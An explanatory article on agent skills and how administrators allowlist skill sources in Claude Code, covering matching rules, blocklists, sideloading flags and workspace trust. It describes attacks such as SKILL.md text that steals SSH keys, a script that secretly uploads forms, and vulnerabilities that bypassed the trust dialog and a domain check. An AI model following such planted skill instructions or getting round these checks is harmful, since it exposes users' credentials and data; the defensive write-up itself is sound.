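# Allowlisting trusted skill sources and registries for AI agents

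## What are agent skills, and where do they come from?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with program code, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An agent is a language model with tools that let it read files and run commands. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the format on 16 October 2025, and by March 2026, as Red Hat noted, many other agents supported it. People share skills the way programmers share software, through public websites and code repositories, so an agent can easily follow instructions that a stranger wrote. One response is a source allowlist, a policy that lets agents load skills only from listed places.

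### One small skill

The one file that every skill must have is SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a page of the company's documentation, explains the format with a skill for handling PDF files. A cut-down version of the folder looks like this:

```
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md
├── FORMS.md
└── scripts/
    └── fill_form.py
```

And its SKILL.md might contain:

```
---
name: pdf-processing
description: Gets text out of PDF files and fills in PDF forms.
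  Use when the user mentions a PDF.
---
To get text, open the file with pdfplumber and go page by page.
To fill in a form, follow FORMS.md and run scripts/fill_form.py.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. The Agent Skills *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Everything below the second row of dashes is the body. The standard sets no format for it, so authors write whatever they think will help the agent. FORMS.md contains more text of the same kind, and fill_form.py is an ordinary Python program.

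### When each part reaches the model

The model reads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the agent program puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before anything the user types. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or less). The body stays on disk until a request matches the description. If the user asks for a summary of a PDF, the model opens SKILL.md, which adds the body to the context, the text the model can see while it works. A summary involves no form, so the model doesn't open FORMS.md or run fill_form.py.

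If the user had wanted a form filled in, the model would have read FORMS.md and run the script. Only a script's output enters the context, so the code would still have stayed out. This saves tokens, as Anthropic points out, but it also means the model ordinarily runs a program it has not read.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, departs from the basic pattern in a few ways. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a setting, `disable-model-invocation`, that keeps a skill's description out of the context, so the skill loads only when the user calls it by name. *Cutting 160 Claude Code skill descriptions to 130 characters* (rulestack, November 2026) reports that the listing of descriptions stops at 30,000 characters, so users with very many skills may lose some. Once loaded, a skill's body stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. An author can also put shell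 commands in SKILL.md. Claude Code runs these and pastes in their output before the model sees the text, so they can run without the model choosing to run them. Administrators can switch this off for most skills.

### Why a skill is riskier than a software package

Half of the risk is familiar from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. A package from either one contains a stranger's program, which runs with the permissions of whoever started it. Similarly, the scripts in a skill run with the agent's permissions, which, as Red Hat observes, are often the user's own. Anthropic's advice is to treat adding a skill like installing software.

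A skill's text matters too, because the model is supposed to do what SKILL.md tells it to do, so a malicious author needs no malicious code. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, reports a finding by the security firm Snyk that three lines of plain text in a SKILL.md were enough to steal SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines. The agent already had tools for reading files and sending data, and often a user has approved those tools earlier for an unrelated purpose. Even the description of an unused skill is normally shown to the model in every session, whereas a software library that no program calls mostly sits idle on disk. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, call the file "operational text" because it affects both which skills an agent picks and what the agent then does.

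How much harm a bad skill can do depends a good deal on the product that runs it. Anthropic's API runs skills in a sealed container with no network access, so a script that tried to send a document to an outside server would fail. In Claude Code, the same script has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. OWASP's warning that skills run with the agent's full privileges applies to both products, but those privileges differ greatly between them.

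Dangerous skills probably don't stand out by asking for a lot of power. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry for an open-source agent named OpenClaw. They ran twelve text-matching rules over the 64,324 skills they could read, looking for signs of privileged actions such as running shell commands, using the network or handling credentials. About 85% matched at least one rule. A web address alone can count as a match, so the figure describes what skills mention and may overstate what they do. Still, a reviewer who treated every match as a warning would be looking at most of the registry.

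### The places skills come from

A source is a place that the agent program or its user fetches a skill from. There are many sources, and they differ mainly in who can add skills to them.

Open registries accept skills from the public. Authors upload their skills to ClawHub, which grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 68,096 on 14 July, by Xiong and Zhang's count. According to OWASP, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account one week old. The other large open registry, skills.sh, belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel and works more like an index. Most of its skills are stored in GitHub repositories, and users install them by giving the repository's owner and name. In September 2026, the counter on its front page, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, showed 1,522,971 skills, while Saha and colleagues had reported 91,000 for the same site in May. Growth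 alone seems unlikely to explain that gap. The counter belongs to an all-time leaderboard, so it may well include skills that their authors have since removed.

Vendors publish skills for their own products. *@skills* (2026), a paper on how the format has spread, counted 138 from Amazon's cloud business AWS, 92 from Google and 379 in Anthropic's official plugin collections. A plugin is an installable package that can hold skills and other components. A catalogue is a file that lists plugins and their addresses, which Claude Code and GitHub Copilot call a marketplace. The install command in Claude Code names the plugin and then its catalogue, as in `skill-creator@claude-plugins-official`. A company can keep its own catalogue in the same format and have its staff decide what goes in. OWASP recommends that enterprises have either an internal mirror of approved skills or an allowlist.

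Many other skills are in ordinary GitHub repositories. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026. According to the paper, these skills have no central registry or package manager, and developers reuse them by copying folders from one repository to another. Some repositories exist mainly to re-host other people's skills. The two largest of these aggregators held 21% of the 56,245 skills in the *@skills* sample. A popular skill can therefore have copies at many addresses, and the owner of each address can edit that copy without the original author knowing.

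Finally, a skill can be a folder on the user's disk. Claude Code reads skills from one folder in the user's home directory and another inside each project, without downloading anything.

### From author to model

The PDF skill can pass through up to five people or machines on its way from its author to a developer who uses it at a company, and each offers a different chance to check it.

1. The author writes the folder and pushes it to a GitHub repository. So can anyone who has stolen the author's login. A signature or a signed build record could tie the files to a particular person or build system, though Red Hat knew of no widely adopted scheme for signing skills in March 2026.
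2. A registry lists the skill. The registry can check who the publisher is, and it can scan the files. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, outside security firms audit every skill in the index, and the site excludes any skill that fails all of the audits. That seems to leave room for one that fails some of them, and Vercel tells users that it cannot guarantee the quality or security of every listing.
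3. An employee adds the skill to the company's catalogue. Here a person can sit down and read the files. But the catalogue entry holds only an address, and unless it also fixes a version, the files at that address can change after the reading.
4. The developer's agent program fetches the files and keeps a copy on disk, the local cache. This is the natural point for a source allowlist, because the program knows which address it is about to contact and can refuse. It can also compute a digest of the files (a short value that changes if any byte does) and compare it with the digest of the version that the employee read.
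5. At the start of a session the program reads the cache and puts the description in front of the model. By now the skill is just some files in a folder, and Red Hat warns that anyone with write access to that folder can alter them. The program could check the digest again here, and could also check whether the company still approves of the source.

An update repeats step 4, often without anyone repeating step 3. Red Hat points out that an automatic upgrade can turn a safe skill malicious. Many skills also skip the registry and the catalogue entirely. For example, a folder that a colleague sends by email goes straight to the disk.

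### What a source allowlist assumes

Using a source allowlist means assuming that skills from approved sources are acceptable. To apply the list, the program checks only whether a skill's source address is on it, without examining what the skill's instructions or scripts would do.

Judging a skill is slow because it means judging prose and code together, and the skill's own labels don't help. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that anyone can describe their skill as "verified" or "official". The address a skill comes from is harder to fake than a description, and comparing two addresses takes no expertise. Anthropic tells users to use only skills that they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic, which amounts to a very short allowlist.

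How much trust an approval requires depends on the source. A company that approves Google's repository is trusting one firm for 92 skills. Approving ClawHub means relying on its admission process to screen tens of thousands of skills from strangers, and attackers have already got malicious skills through it. The company's own catalogue requires the least trust, provided that somebody reads what goes into it. In all of these cases, the approval also covers whatever is added later, including anything an intruder might put there. It can also extend to text hosted elsewhere, because a skill can instruct the model to fetch a web page and act on it. Anthropic warns that a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if that page changes.

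Agent products also have lists of permitted commands and network domains, which are easy to confuse with a source allowlist but apply after a skill has loaded. For example, a copy of the PDF skill from an unknown repository might include a fill_form.py that secretly uploads each form to a stranger's server. A source allowlist would block the whole folder. A command list that permits Python would let the script run. A domain list that omits the server would block the upload but leave the skill's instructions in the model's context. If the same folder were in an approved catalogue, the source allowlist would let it through, and only the domain list could stop the upload.

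A domain list also cannot replace a source allowlist, because most developers need github.com, and permitting that domain permits every repository on it.

Claude Code also has rules that permit skills by name, such as `Skill(commit)`, but a name doesn't show where a skill came from. The most confusing case is the `allowed-tools` field, which a skill's author can set in SKILL.md. In Claude Code, this field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user during that turn, and every other tool remains available under the usual rules. Red Hat, however, describes the field as a way to limit the agent's tools. Because the skill's author writes the list, Anthropic advises users to review a project's skills before they mark its repository as trusted.

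## How does an agent check a source against an allowlist?

In Claude Code, the source allowlist is a setting named `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which lists catalogue addresses. Claude Code adds a catalogue, or fetches plugins through one, only if the catalogue's own address matches an entry. Anthropic has published the rules for this check in detail, which makes it a good example. GitHub (2026) has since given Copilot a setting of the same name.

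### Unset, empty, or a list

The setting has three possible states, according to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*. If an administrator leaves it out, users can add any catalogue they like. If its value is an empty list, written `[]`, Claude Code refuses every catalogue, including Anthropic's official one. If the list has entries, users can add only catalogues that match one of them. This policy permits the official catalogue and no other:

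```json
{
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "anthropics/claude-plugins-official" }
  ]
}
```

An administrator who later wants to withdraw that permission has to be careful, because deleting the entry leaves an empty list, which blocks every source, while deleting the whole setting allows every source.

The setting's name can cause a similar problem. Since August 2026, Claude Code has also accepted the spelling `allowedMarketplaces`. Anthropic notes that versions before 2.1.232 ignore it, so a company that uses only the new spelling has no allowlist on laptops running those versions.

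The allowlist applies to catalogues. An administrator needs other settings to block ordinary skills in local folders or command-line flags that load a plugin for one session.

### Where the policy sits, and why users can't change it

In Claude Code, `strictKnownMarketplaces` works only in managed settings, which an administrator deploys. These settings override the user's files, the project's files and the `--settings` flag, so none of them can loosen the list.

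A policy can reach a machine by four routes. This table follows Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, with the highest-ranked route at the top:

| Route | Where the policy sits | When Claude Code reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Server-managed settings | Anthropic's servers or the company's own gateway, with a copy on the machine | At startup, then every hour |
| Device management | A macOS configuration profile, or the machine-wide (HKLM) part of the Windows registry | At startup, then every 30 minutes |
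| File | `managed-settings.json` in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux | At startup, and whenever the file changes |
| User registry | The user's own (HKCU) part of the Windows registry | At startup, then every 30 minutes |

The reading times matter when a company needs to drop a source quickly, because a session that is already running could keep using the old list for up to an hour if the policy comes from Anthropic's servers.

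How well the list resists tampering depends on the route. On an ordinary Linux machine, writing to `/etc/claude-code/` takes administrator rights, so most users can't edit a list there, though a developer with full rights over their own laptop can. In WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows, users can write to that folder, according to Anthropic. Users can also write to the HKCU registry, so Claude Code reads it only when no administrator's policy is present. An administrator's file that exists but can't be read still counts as present, so damaging the file doesn't make the user's registry value take effect. Claude Code keeps a copy of the server-managed policy on disk, and since 31 October 2026 it has refused a copy that fails verification, according to a changelog entry from Anthropic (2026) about Team and Enterprise logins.

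A company that sets policies through two routes can accidentally disable its allowlist. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked route that contains any policy and ignores most of what is in the others. For example, a security team might put the allowlist in a file on every laptop, and months later a different team might use the web console to set a default model. Because the console outranks the file, Claude Code then uses the console's policy, which has no allowlist, and lets users add any catalogue. Anthropic lists several settings that Claude Code reads from every administrator's route, but the allowlist setting, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, isn't among them. Claude Code doesn't warn users that it skipped a policy, though the `/status` command lists which policies it used and which it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, an administrator can also tell Claude Code to combine the policies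 from different routes.

When the allowlist is set through files, several teams can each keep a file in the `managed-settings.d` folder. Claude Code merges these files and combines their lists, so a second team's file can add catalogues to the allowlist but can't remove any, and an empty list in one file doesn't cancel the entries in another.

Some ways of delivering an allowlist don't work for every session. A session in Anthropic's cloud can't read a file on the developer's laptop, so its allowlist has to come from the server-managed policy. Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app that also runs on Claude Code, never fetches that policy from the console, so on a user's own machine its allowlist has to come from device management or a file. The claude.ai website partly makes up for this by applying the console's lists when someone adds a catalogue there from a git repository. A program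 that launches Claude Code, such as an editor extension, can also pass in an allowlist, but Claude Code ignores it if the managed settings in force already contain one.

### When the check runs

Suppose a developer types `/plugin marketplace add acme-corp/approved-plugins`. The request goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code turns the text into a source with a type and some fields. Here the type is `github` and the `repo` field is `acme-corp/approved-plugins`. If the developer had added `@v2.0` at the end, the source would also have a `ref` field, which names a branch or tag of the repository. A web address or a folder path would produce a source of a different type.
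2. It compares the source with the allowlist, and also with a blocklist if the administrator has set one. If the source fails, the developer gets an error that names the managed policy, and the process stops.
3. Only now does Claude Code contact GitHub and copy the repository to disk.
4. It reads the catalogue file in the repository and registers the catalogue under the name given there.

Claude Code compares the source with the allowlist before any network or file access. A refused repository is therefore never saved to disk, where another program might open it, and the server at a refused address receives no request. But Claude Code hasn't read the catalogue at that point, so it can't check the sources of the plugins listed there.

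Claude Code repeats the same comparison when a user installs a plugin, when a plugin updates, and when Claude Code refreshes its copy of the catalogue, including when updates and refreshes run automatically in the background. In December 2025, Anthropic's documentation described a check on new additions only. Version 2.1.117, released in April 2026, began checking both lists at the later steps too, according to its release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*.

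The extension closed a large gap. Suppose a developer added a stranger's catalogue in November and the company introduced an allowlist in December. If Claude Code checked only additions, the catalogue would stay registered, and the developer could keep installing plugins from it and receiving new versions of those already installed. The policy would not have affected the catalogues people already used, which are probably the ones that prompted it. Removing an entry from the list would have affected only machines that had not yet added that catalogue. Now the removal blocks new files from the catalogue on every machine, once each session has read the new policy.

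The allowlist check doesn't seem to block plugins that are already installed. Anthropic lists adding, installing, updating, refreshing and auto-updating as the points where the check runs, but not loading a plugin at the start of a session. A plugin installed from a source the company has since dropped therefore stays in the local cache and probably keeps working. An administrator can turn it off by setting it to `false` in `enabledPlugins`, a separate setting that switches individual plugins on and off by name.

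### How a source matches an entry

Most entries require an exact match. For a single GitHub repository, the `repo` field must be the same in the request and the entry. The optional `ref` field and the optional `path` field, which gives the location of the catalogue file in the repository, must each be the same in both or absent from both. An entry for `acme-corp/plugins` with no `ref` therefore doesn't cover a request for `acme-corp/plugins` with the `ref` `main`, even if `main` is the default branch and the files would be identical.

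An exact match on a full web address compares it character by character. Claude Code treats two addresses as different if only one ends in a slash or `.git`, or if one begins with `ssh://` and the other with `https://`. People write the same git repository's address in all of these ways, so listing one literal address tends to block some legitimate requests.

Three kinds of entry cover more than one source:

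- An owner wildcard such as `acme-corp/*` covers every repository under one GitHub account. Claude Code has accepted it since 6 August 2026 (version 2.1.223). The star can replace only the whole repository name, so `*/plugins` and `acme-corp/tools-*` are invalid and match nothing.
- A host pattern is a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text, that Claude Code compares with the name of the server. It covers every repository on a matching server, whether the request uses `https://`, `ssh://` or git's short form `git@git.example.com:tools/plugins.git`. Claude Code counts every source of type `github` as being on github.com. A local folder has no host, so no host pattern can match it.
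- A path pattern is a regular expression for folders on the machine itself. `^/opt/approved/` covers everything inside that folder, and `.*` covers the entire disk.

Anthropic recommends host patterns for companies that run their own git server, because a single entry covers all the forms of each address. Claude Code reads a host only from addresses that have a scheme such as `https://` or the `user@host:path` shape. It treats any other address as having no host, so no host pattern in the allowlist can match it. Before version 2.1.234, Claude Code also took a host from some forms that git doesn't treat as SSH addresses, so the check could approve one host while git interpreted the address differently.

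### A worked example

The following list has four entries: one repository at a fixed version, another with no version, one address on the company's git server, and one local folder.

```json
{
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "acme-corp/audit-tools", "ref": "v2.0" },
    { "source": "github", "repo": "acme-corp/approved-plugins" },
    { "source": "git", "url": "https://git.example.com/tools/plugins.git" },
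    { "source": "pathPattern", "pathPattern": "^/opt/approved/" }
  ]
}
```

Here is what happens to nine requests:

| Requested source | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `acme-corp/approved-plugins` | Allowed | Same `repo`, and no `ref` on either side |
| `acme-corp/approved-plugins@main` | Refused | The request has a `ref` and the entry has none |
| `acme-corp/audit-tools@v2.0` | Allowed | Same `repo` and same `ref` |
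| `acme-corp/audit-tools` | Refused | The entry has a `ref` and the request has none |
| `https://git.example.com/tools/plugins.git` | Allowed | Identical to the address in the list |
| `ssh://git@git.example.com/tools/plugins.git` | Refused | Same repository, but a different address |
| `/opt/approved/design` | Allowed | The path begins with `/opt/approved/` |
| `/opt/approved-old/design` | Refused | After `approved` the pattern needs a slash, and the path has a hyphen |
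| `anthropics/claude-plugins-official` | Refused | No entry covers it |

The agent refuses a request with no `ref` because that request would fetch whatever is on the default branch today. That may be quite different from version 2.0 of the audit tools, which someone at the company presumably reviewed and approved. Even a request with a matching `ref` may fetch different code from what was approved, because a `ref` can name a branch, and a branch moves whenever someone pushes to it. Tags move less often, but a repository's owner can move those too.

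The `ssh://` refusal serves no such purpose. Both addresses lead to the same files, and a developer whose machine is set up for SSH will be annoyed. The administrator could replace the third entry with this one:

```json
{ "source": "hostPattern", "hostPattern": "^git\\.example\\.com$" }
```

Both forms now work, but so does every other repository on that server, including any that an employee set up as a quick experiment. Whether this is acceptable depends on who can create repositories there, which on a company's internal server is usually staff.

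The path pattern doesn't control who can write to `/opt/approved/`. If developers can, any of them can copy a stranger's catalogue into the folder and add it from there, and Claude Code will allow it.

### Patterns that let in too much

Overly broad allowlist entries can survive for a long time because they produce no errors. They mostly come from regular expressions. When an entry is too narrow, a developer sees an error and complains, and the administrator fixes the list.

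In a regular expression, an unescaped dot matches any character. The pattern `^git.example.com$` therefore matches both `git.example.com` and `git-example.com`, a separate domain that anybody could register. To match only a dot, the pattern needs a backslash before it, as in `git\.example\.com`. The policy is a JSON file, and JSON requires a second backslash before the first, so the entry above uses `\\.`.

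Another common mistake is to leave out an anchor. `^` ties a pattern to the start of the text and `$` ties it to the end. Without them, a pattern can match anywhere. The pattern `^git\.example\.com` has no `$`, so it also matches `git.example.com.attacker.net`, which the owner of attacker.net can easily create. Without the `^`, the path pattern `/opt/approved/` also matches `/home/sam/opt/approved/`, a folder Sam can create without approval. `^/opt/approved` lacks the final slash, so it also matches `/opt/approved-old/` from the example.

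The pattern `^github\.com$` contains neither mistake, but it may be the worst entry of all. Like a domain list that permits github.com, it admits every account there, including one an attacker has just created. A company whose own catalogues are spread over many repositories may be tempted to use it as a shortcut. Until August 2026, the alternative was to list each repository separately. Now an owner wildcard can cover all the repositories in one account.

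Administrators can easily test a pattern by trying to add a catalogue at a lookalike address that doesn't exist. Claude Code applies the list before it uses the network, so the error will mention the managed policy if the pattern blocks the address, or a failed download if the pattern allows it.

Anthropic made the missing-anchor mistake in another part of Claude Code, the WebFetch tool, which reads web pages for the model. WebFetch could contact a set of trusted domains, such as docs.python.org and modelcontextprotocol.io, without asking the user. It checked whether an address was on a trusted domain with `startsWith()`, which tests whether one piece of text begins with another. An attacker could therefore register a name like `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`, which would pass the check. Claude Code could then send requests to the attacker's server without the user's consent, possibly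 with private data in them. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24052, with a high severity of 7.1. It affected every version before 1.0.111.

The same reasoning applies to catalogues, although the flaw didn't involve them. Whoever owns `example.com` can put anything in front of it, so the end of a domain name shows who controls it. A comparison that looks only at the beginning tests the part an attacker can choose freely. Folder paths and GitHub addresses have the owner on the left instead. `^/opt/approved/` is therefore a safe pattern without a `$`, while a host pattern without one can match a domain that an attacker owns.

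### The blocklist

A companion setting, `blockedMarketplaces`, lists catalogues that Claude Code must refuse. It takes the same kinds of entry as the allowlist, and Claude Code checks it at the same points, before any download. For example, an administrator might allow `acme-corp/*` but block one unmaintained repository in that account.

A blocklist alone is a poor defence, because blocking a malicious GitHub account doesn't block the next one its owner opens. A blocklist suits a company that wants to leave its developers free to choose and only needs to stop them using a few catalogues it already knows are bad.

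Anthropic has made Claude Code match addresses more loosely against the blocklist than against the allowlist. Loose matching is dangerous in an allowlist, where failing to recognise an address only means refusing a harmless source, but the same failure in a blocklist lets in a source the administrator wanted to keep out. A host pattern in the blocklist can therefore find a host in more forms of address than the same pattern in the allowlist can. When a user adds the `https://` address of a repository, Claude Code also ignores a `.git` at the end and any branch name after a `#` when comparing it with the blocked addresses.

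That last rule dates from 13 August 2026 (version 2.1.232). Before then, Claude Code applied a blocked web address only when it downloaded a catalogue file directly from that address, not when it cloned the address as a git repository. The same update made Claude Code clone plain gitlab.com addresses, as it already did with github.com ones, so without the new rule, more block entries would have stopped working.

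Wildcards also don't work in older versions of Claude Code. Before version 2.1.223, it read an entry such as `untrusted-org/*` as a repository literally named `*`, which doesn't exist. An allowlist with that entry let in nothing under the account, which someone would soon notice, but a blocklist with it let in everything. A company with a mixture of versions can use `requiredMinimumVersion`, which stops outdated copies of Claude Code from starting but doesn't end sessions that are already open.

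### Registering a catalogue without restricting others

Permission to add a catalogue doesn't put it on anyone's machine. With only an allowlist in place, each developer still has to type the command that adds the company's catalogue. A third setting, `extraKnownMarketplaces`, does this for them. It gives each catalogue a name and a source, and Claude Code registers any that it doesn't already have. Used alone, it restricts nothing, and users remain free to add whatever else they like. A company that wants both effects puts both settings in the same file:

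```json
{
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "acme-corp/approved-plugins" }
  ],
  "extraKnownMarketplaces": {
    "acme-tools": {
      "source": { "source": "github", "repo": "acme-corp/approved-plugins" }
    }
  }
}
```

The two descriptions of the source should be identical, including the `ref`, because matching is exact. The second setting has to name a single repository, so an owner wildcard won't work there.

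Claude Code automatically registers only one catalogue, Anthropic's official one, and only if the allowlist permits it. If Claude Code has ever started on a machine under an empty allowlist, it records that the policy blocked the official catalogue and doesn't try again when the policy changes. An administrator who starts with an empty allowlist and later relaxes it should therefore register the official catalogue explicitly.

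Unlike the allowlist, `extraKnownMarketplaces` also works in ordinary settings files, including a project's own. A developer who clones a repository and marks its folder as trusted may therefore get whatever catalogues the project's author chose, without being asked about them separately. An allowlist in managed settings still applies to those catalogues, so it is useful even in a company whose developers would never knowingly add an unfamiliar one.

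A developer who installs `formatter@acme-tools` is relying on the catalogue's name, but if a user adds a second catalogue with the same name, it replaces the first. If an attacker's catalogue replaced `acme-tools` this way, the developer's usual command could install the attacker's formatter. A tight allowlist prevents this because it compares addresses, and the attacker's address isn't on it. A loose pattern, such as the one that admits all of github.com, would allow an attacker's catalogue hosted there.

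Since a change Anthropic made on 9 November 2026, users can't add a catalogue named `acme-tools` from another source if managed settings declare one with that name. Claude Code hides any existing entry with that name that came from elsewhere, and reinstalls its plugins from the declared catalogue if they are listed there. Anthropic also reserves names for its own catalogues, such as `claude-plugins-official`, and blocks imitations like `official-claude-plugins`. Claude Code checks the reserved names every time it loads a catalogue, so a catalogue that a user has already registered stops loading if Anthropic later reserves its name.

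## Which skills arrive without coming from a registry?

A catalogue allowlist covers only skills in plugins that the agent fetches through a catalogue. Claude Code also loads skills from folders on disk, command-line flags, the user's online account and tool servers, and it doesn't check ordinary skills from those places against the `strictKnownMarketplaces` allowlist. Even if a company sets that list to `[]`, its agents can still follow a stranger's skill that came with a cloned repository.

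The main control for these other routes is `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, which works only in managed settings. According to Anthropic, it can lock four kinds of customisation that users and projects supply: skills, agents, MCP servers, and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session). The value `true` locks all four, while a list such as `["skills"]` locks only those listed. Even with the skills lock on, skills can still arrive by several routes.

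### Personal and project folders

By default, Claude Code loads every skill in the user's personal folder, `~/.claude/skills/`, for all of that user's projects on the machine. It also watches the folder for changes, so if a developer unzips a colleague's PDF skill there, the skill is usually available in the current session.

A project's skills are in `.claude/skills/` in its repository, so they arrive with a `git clone`. Claude Code reads this folder in the directory where the session starts and in every parent directory up to the root of the repository. It also loads skills from a subdirectory's own `.claude/skills/` folder when the model first reads or edits a file in that subdirectory, so a reviewer who checks only the top-level folder can miss some skills.

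A project skill can also replace one that comes with Claude Code. If the repository has a skill named `code-review`, the command `/code-review` runs the repository's version, according to Anthropic's rules for skills that share a name. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code has also told the model to run a skill named `verify` or `simplify` before most commits, if the user or the project has one when the session starts. This is useful for a team that wrote its own `verify` skill, but in a stranger's repository the model may follow the stranger's instructions before most commits without the developer typing the skill's name.

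The skills lock stops Claude Code from loading skills from either folder and older command files from `.claude/commands/`. Claude Code still loads its bundled skills, skills in most plugins, and skills that an administrator puts in the managed settings directory (`/etc/claude-code/.claude/skills/` on Linux). A company that turns on the lock can move its in-house skills to that directory or package them as a plugin in its own catalogue.

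The lock leaves SKILL.md files in place, so the model can still open one in a repository as a text file. If a README contains an instruction to read that file, the effect might be much the same as loading the skill.

### Plugins kept in the same folders

A skill folder becomes a plugin if it also contains `.claude-plugin/plugin.json`. Claude Code can then load `pdf-processing` as `pdf-processing@skills-dir`, with its own agents, hooks and MCP servers. Although this kind of plugin doesn't come from a catalogue, Claude Code gives it its own source type, `skills-dir`, so that the catalogue settings can refer to it.

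Any allowlist, even an empty one, stops Claude Code from loading these plugins, unless the list contains the entry `{ "source": "skills-dir" }`. The same entry in `blockedMarketplaces` blocks them without restricting any catalogue. Neither setting affects an ordinary skill in the next folder:

| Policy or condition | Ordinary skill | Plugin in a skills folder |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist without a `skills-dir` entry | Loads | Blocked |
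| Blocklist with a `skills-dir` entry | Loads | Blocked |
| `strictPluginOnlyCustomization: ["skills"]` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `strictPluginOnlyCustomization: ["mcp"]` | Loads | Blocked |
| Non-interactive run in a project folder that nobody has trusted | Loads | Blocked |

Locking any of the four kinds also blocks plugins in skills folders (fourth row), because Claude Code treats those plugins as the user's own customisation. This may surprise an administrator who wanted to lock only MCP servers.

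Plugins can do more than ordinary skills, which is presumably why the rules for them are stricter, but the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. An ordinary skill can include scripts, declare hooks that keep running for the rest of the session once someone invokes it, and use `allowed-tools` to let the agent use certain tools without asking. An administrator who tests an allowlist by putting a plugin in `~/.claude/skills/` will see it fail to load, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the folder is closed to ordinary skills too.

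### The workspace trust dialog

When a developer starts an interactive session in a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust that folder. Without the skills lock, this workspace trust dialog may be the only check before a cloned repository's skills reach the model.

Accepting the trust prompt covers much more than skills. Claude Code will also use the repository's list of extra catalogues, load plugins from its skills folder, and run certain helper commands named in its settings file. MCP servers that the project defines normally have a separate approval prompt. Claude Code saves the trust decision for each directory, except the home directory, where Anthropic says it lasts for one session. A developer who trusted a repository in March will therefore probably not be asked again when a `git pull` brings in a new skill in June.

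The dialog appears only in interactive sessions. People also run Claude Code non-interactively, with `claude -p`, in scripts and automated builds. Anthropic warns that in this mode Claude Code applies a project skill's `allowed-tools` even in a folder the user has never trusted. If a build server runs `claude -p` on every proposed change to an open-source project, a stranger could propose a change that adds a skill with its own tools pre-approved, and that approval could take effect on the server before any maintainer had read the skill.

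Anthropic described this differently in its May 2026 documentation, saying that a project skill's `allowed-tools` took effect only after the user accepted the dialog. Either the product changed or the earlier description was wrong, so a company that wrote its rules in May should check them. Settings files were stricter, at least in July, when Anthropic said that permission rules in a repository's settings file applied only after the user granted trust. Since version 2.1.282, an administrator can set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills. The skills still load, but the agent has to follow the company's permission rules and ask the user as normal.

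Some other products don't load a project's skills unless the user trusts the folder. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes this rule for the agent Bob, and Snowflake describes it for CoCo Desktop, though adding a workspace to CoCo Desktop's Agent Manager trusts it automatically. These designs still depend on the user choosing sensibly which folders to trust. Google's *Trusted Folders* says that Gemini CLI scans the folder first and lists the skills, hooks and MCP servers it finds, so the user can at least see what an unfamiliar repository contains before deciding.

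### Two failures of workspace trust

Claude Code's workspace trust dialog had a serious flaw, which OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) records as GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7 and CVE-2026-33068. Claude Code determined the session's permission mode, which governs how often the agent must ask before acting, and only then decided whether to show the dialog. It determined the mode partly from the repository's own settings file, so a malicious repository could select a permissive mode and make Claude Code skip the dialog without telling the user. The agent could then run tools with few or no questions in a folder the user had never agreed to trust.

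OSV rates the severity as high. Version 2.1.53 fixed the flaw, and users with automatic updates had the fix before OSV published the entry in March. A company can't rely on `requiredMinimumVersion` to keep out copies without the fix, because Claude Code has supported that setting only since version 2.1.163. The company has to find and update those copies some other way.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose registry is ClawHub, comes with channel plugins that connect it to chat services. Before version 2026.4.10, when a user set up a channel, OpenClaw looked for a plugin with the right name in the current workspace before checking its bundled plugins. It could therefore load a workspace plugin in place of a bundled one with the same name, without the trust checks that should have applied. OSV's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10.

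A source allowlist that covered only downloads would not have caught the OpenClaw flaw, because OpenClaw didn't need to download anything. The user asked for a component that came with the product, and OpenClaw used a file already on the disk that had the same name. Claude Code's rule for `/code-review` works similarly, but it is a documented feature. Plugin skills avoid the problem by putting the plugin's name first, as in `/my-plugin:review`.

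### Loading for a single run

A user can load a plugin for one session by starting Claude Code with `--plugin-dir` and a folder, or `--plugin-url` and a web address. Developers need this method, called sideloading, to test a plugin before publishing it. By default, Claude Code accepts these flags even if the company has an allowlist, so a user can bypass the list with either one.

The managed setting `disableSideloadFlags`, available since version 2.1.193, blocks this route. If a user passes a forbidden flag, Claude Code exits with an error that names the flag. The setting also rejects `--agents`, which defines agents for the session, and `--mcp-config`, which adds MCP servers, except when those servers run inside the application that launched Claude Code. Later versions extended the setting to two less obvious ways to load a plugin folder. Version 2.1.280 added the `CLAUDE_CODE_PLUGIN_DIRS`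 environment variable, and version 2.1.301 added an option in Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build on Claude Code.

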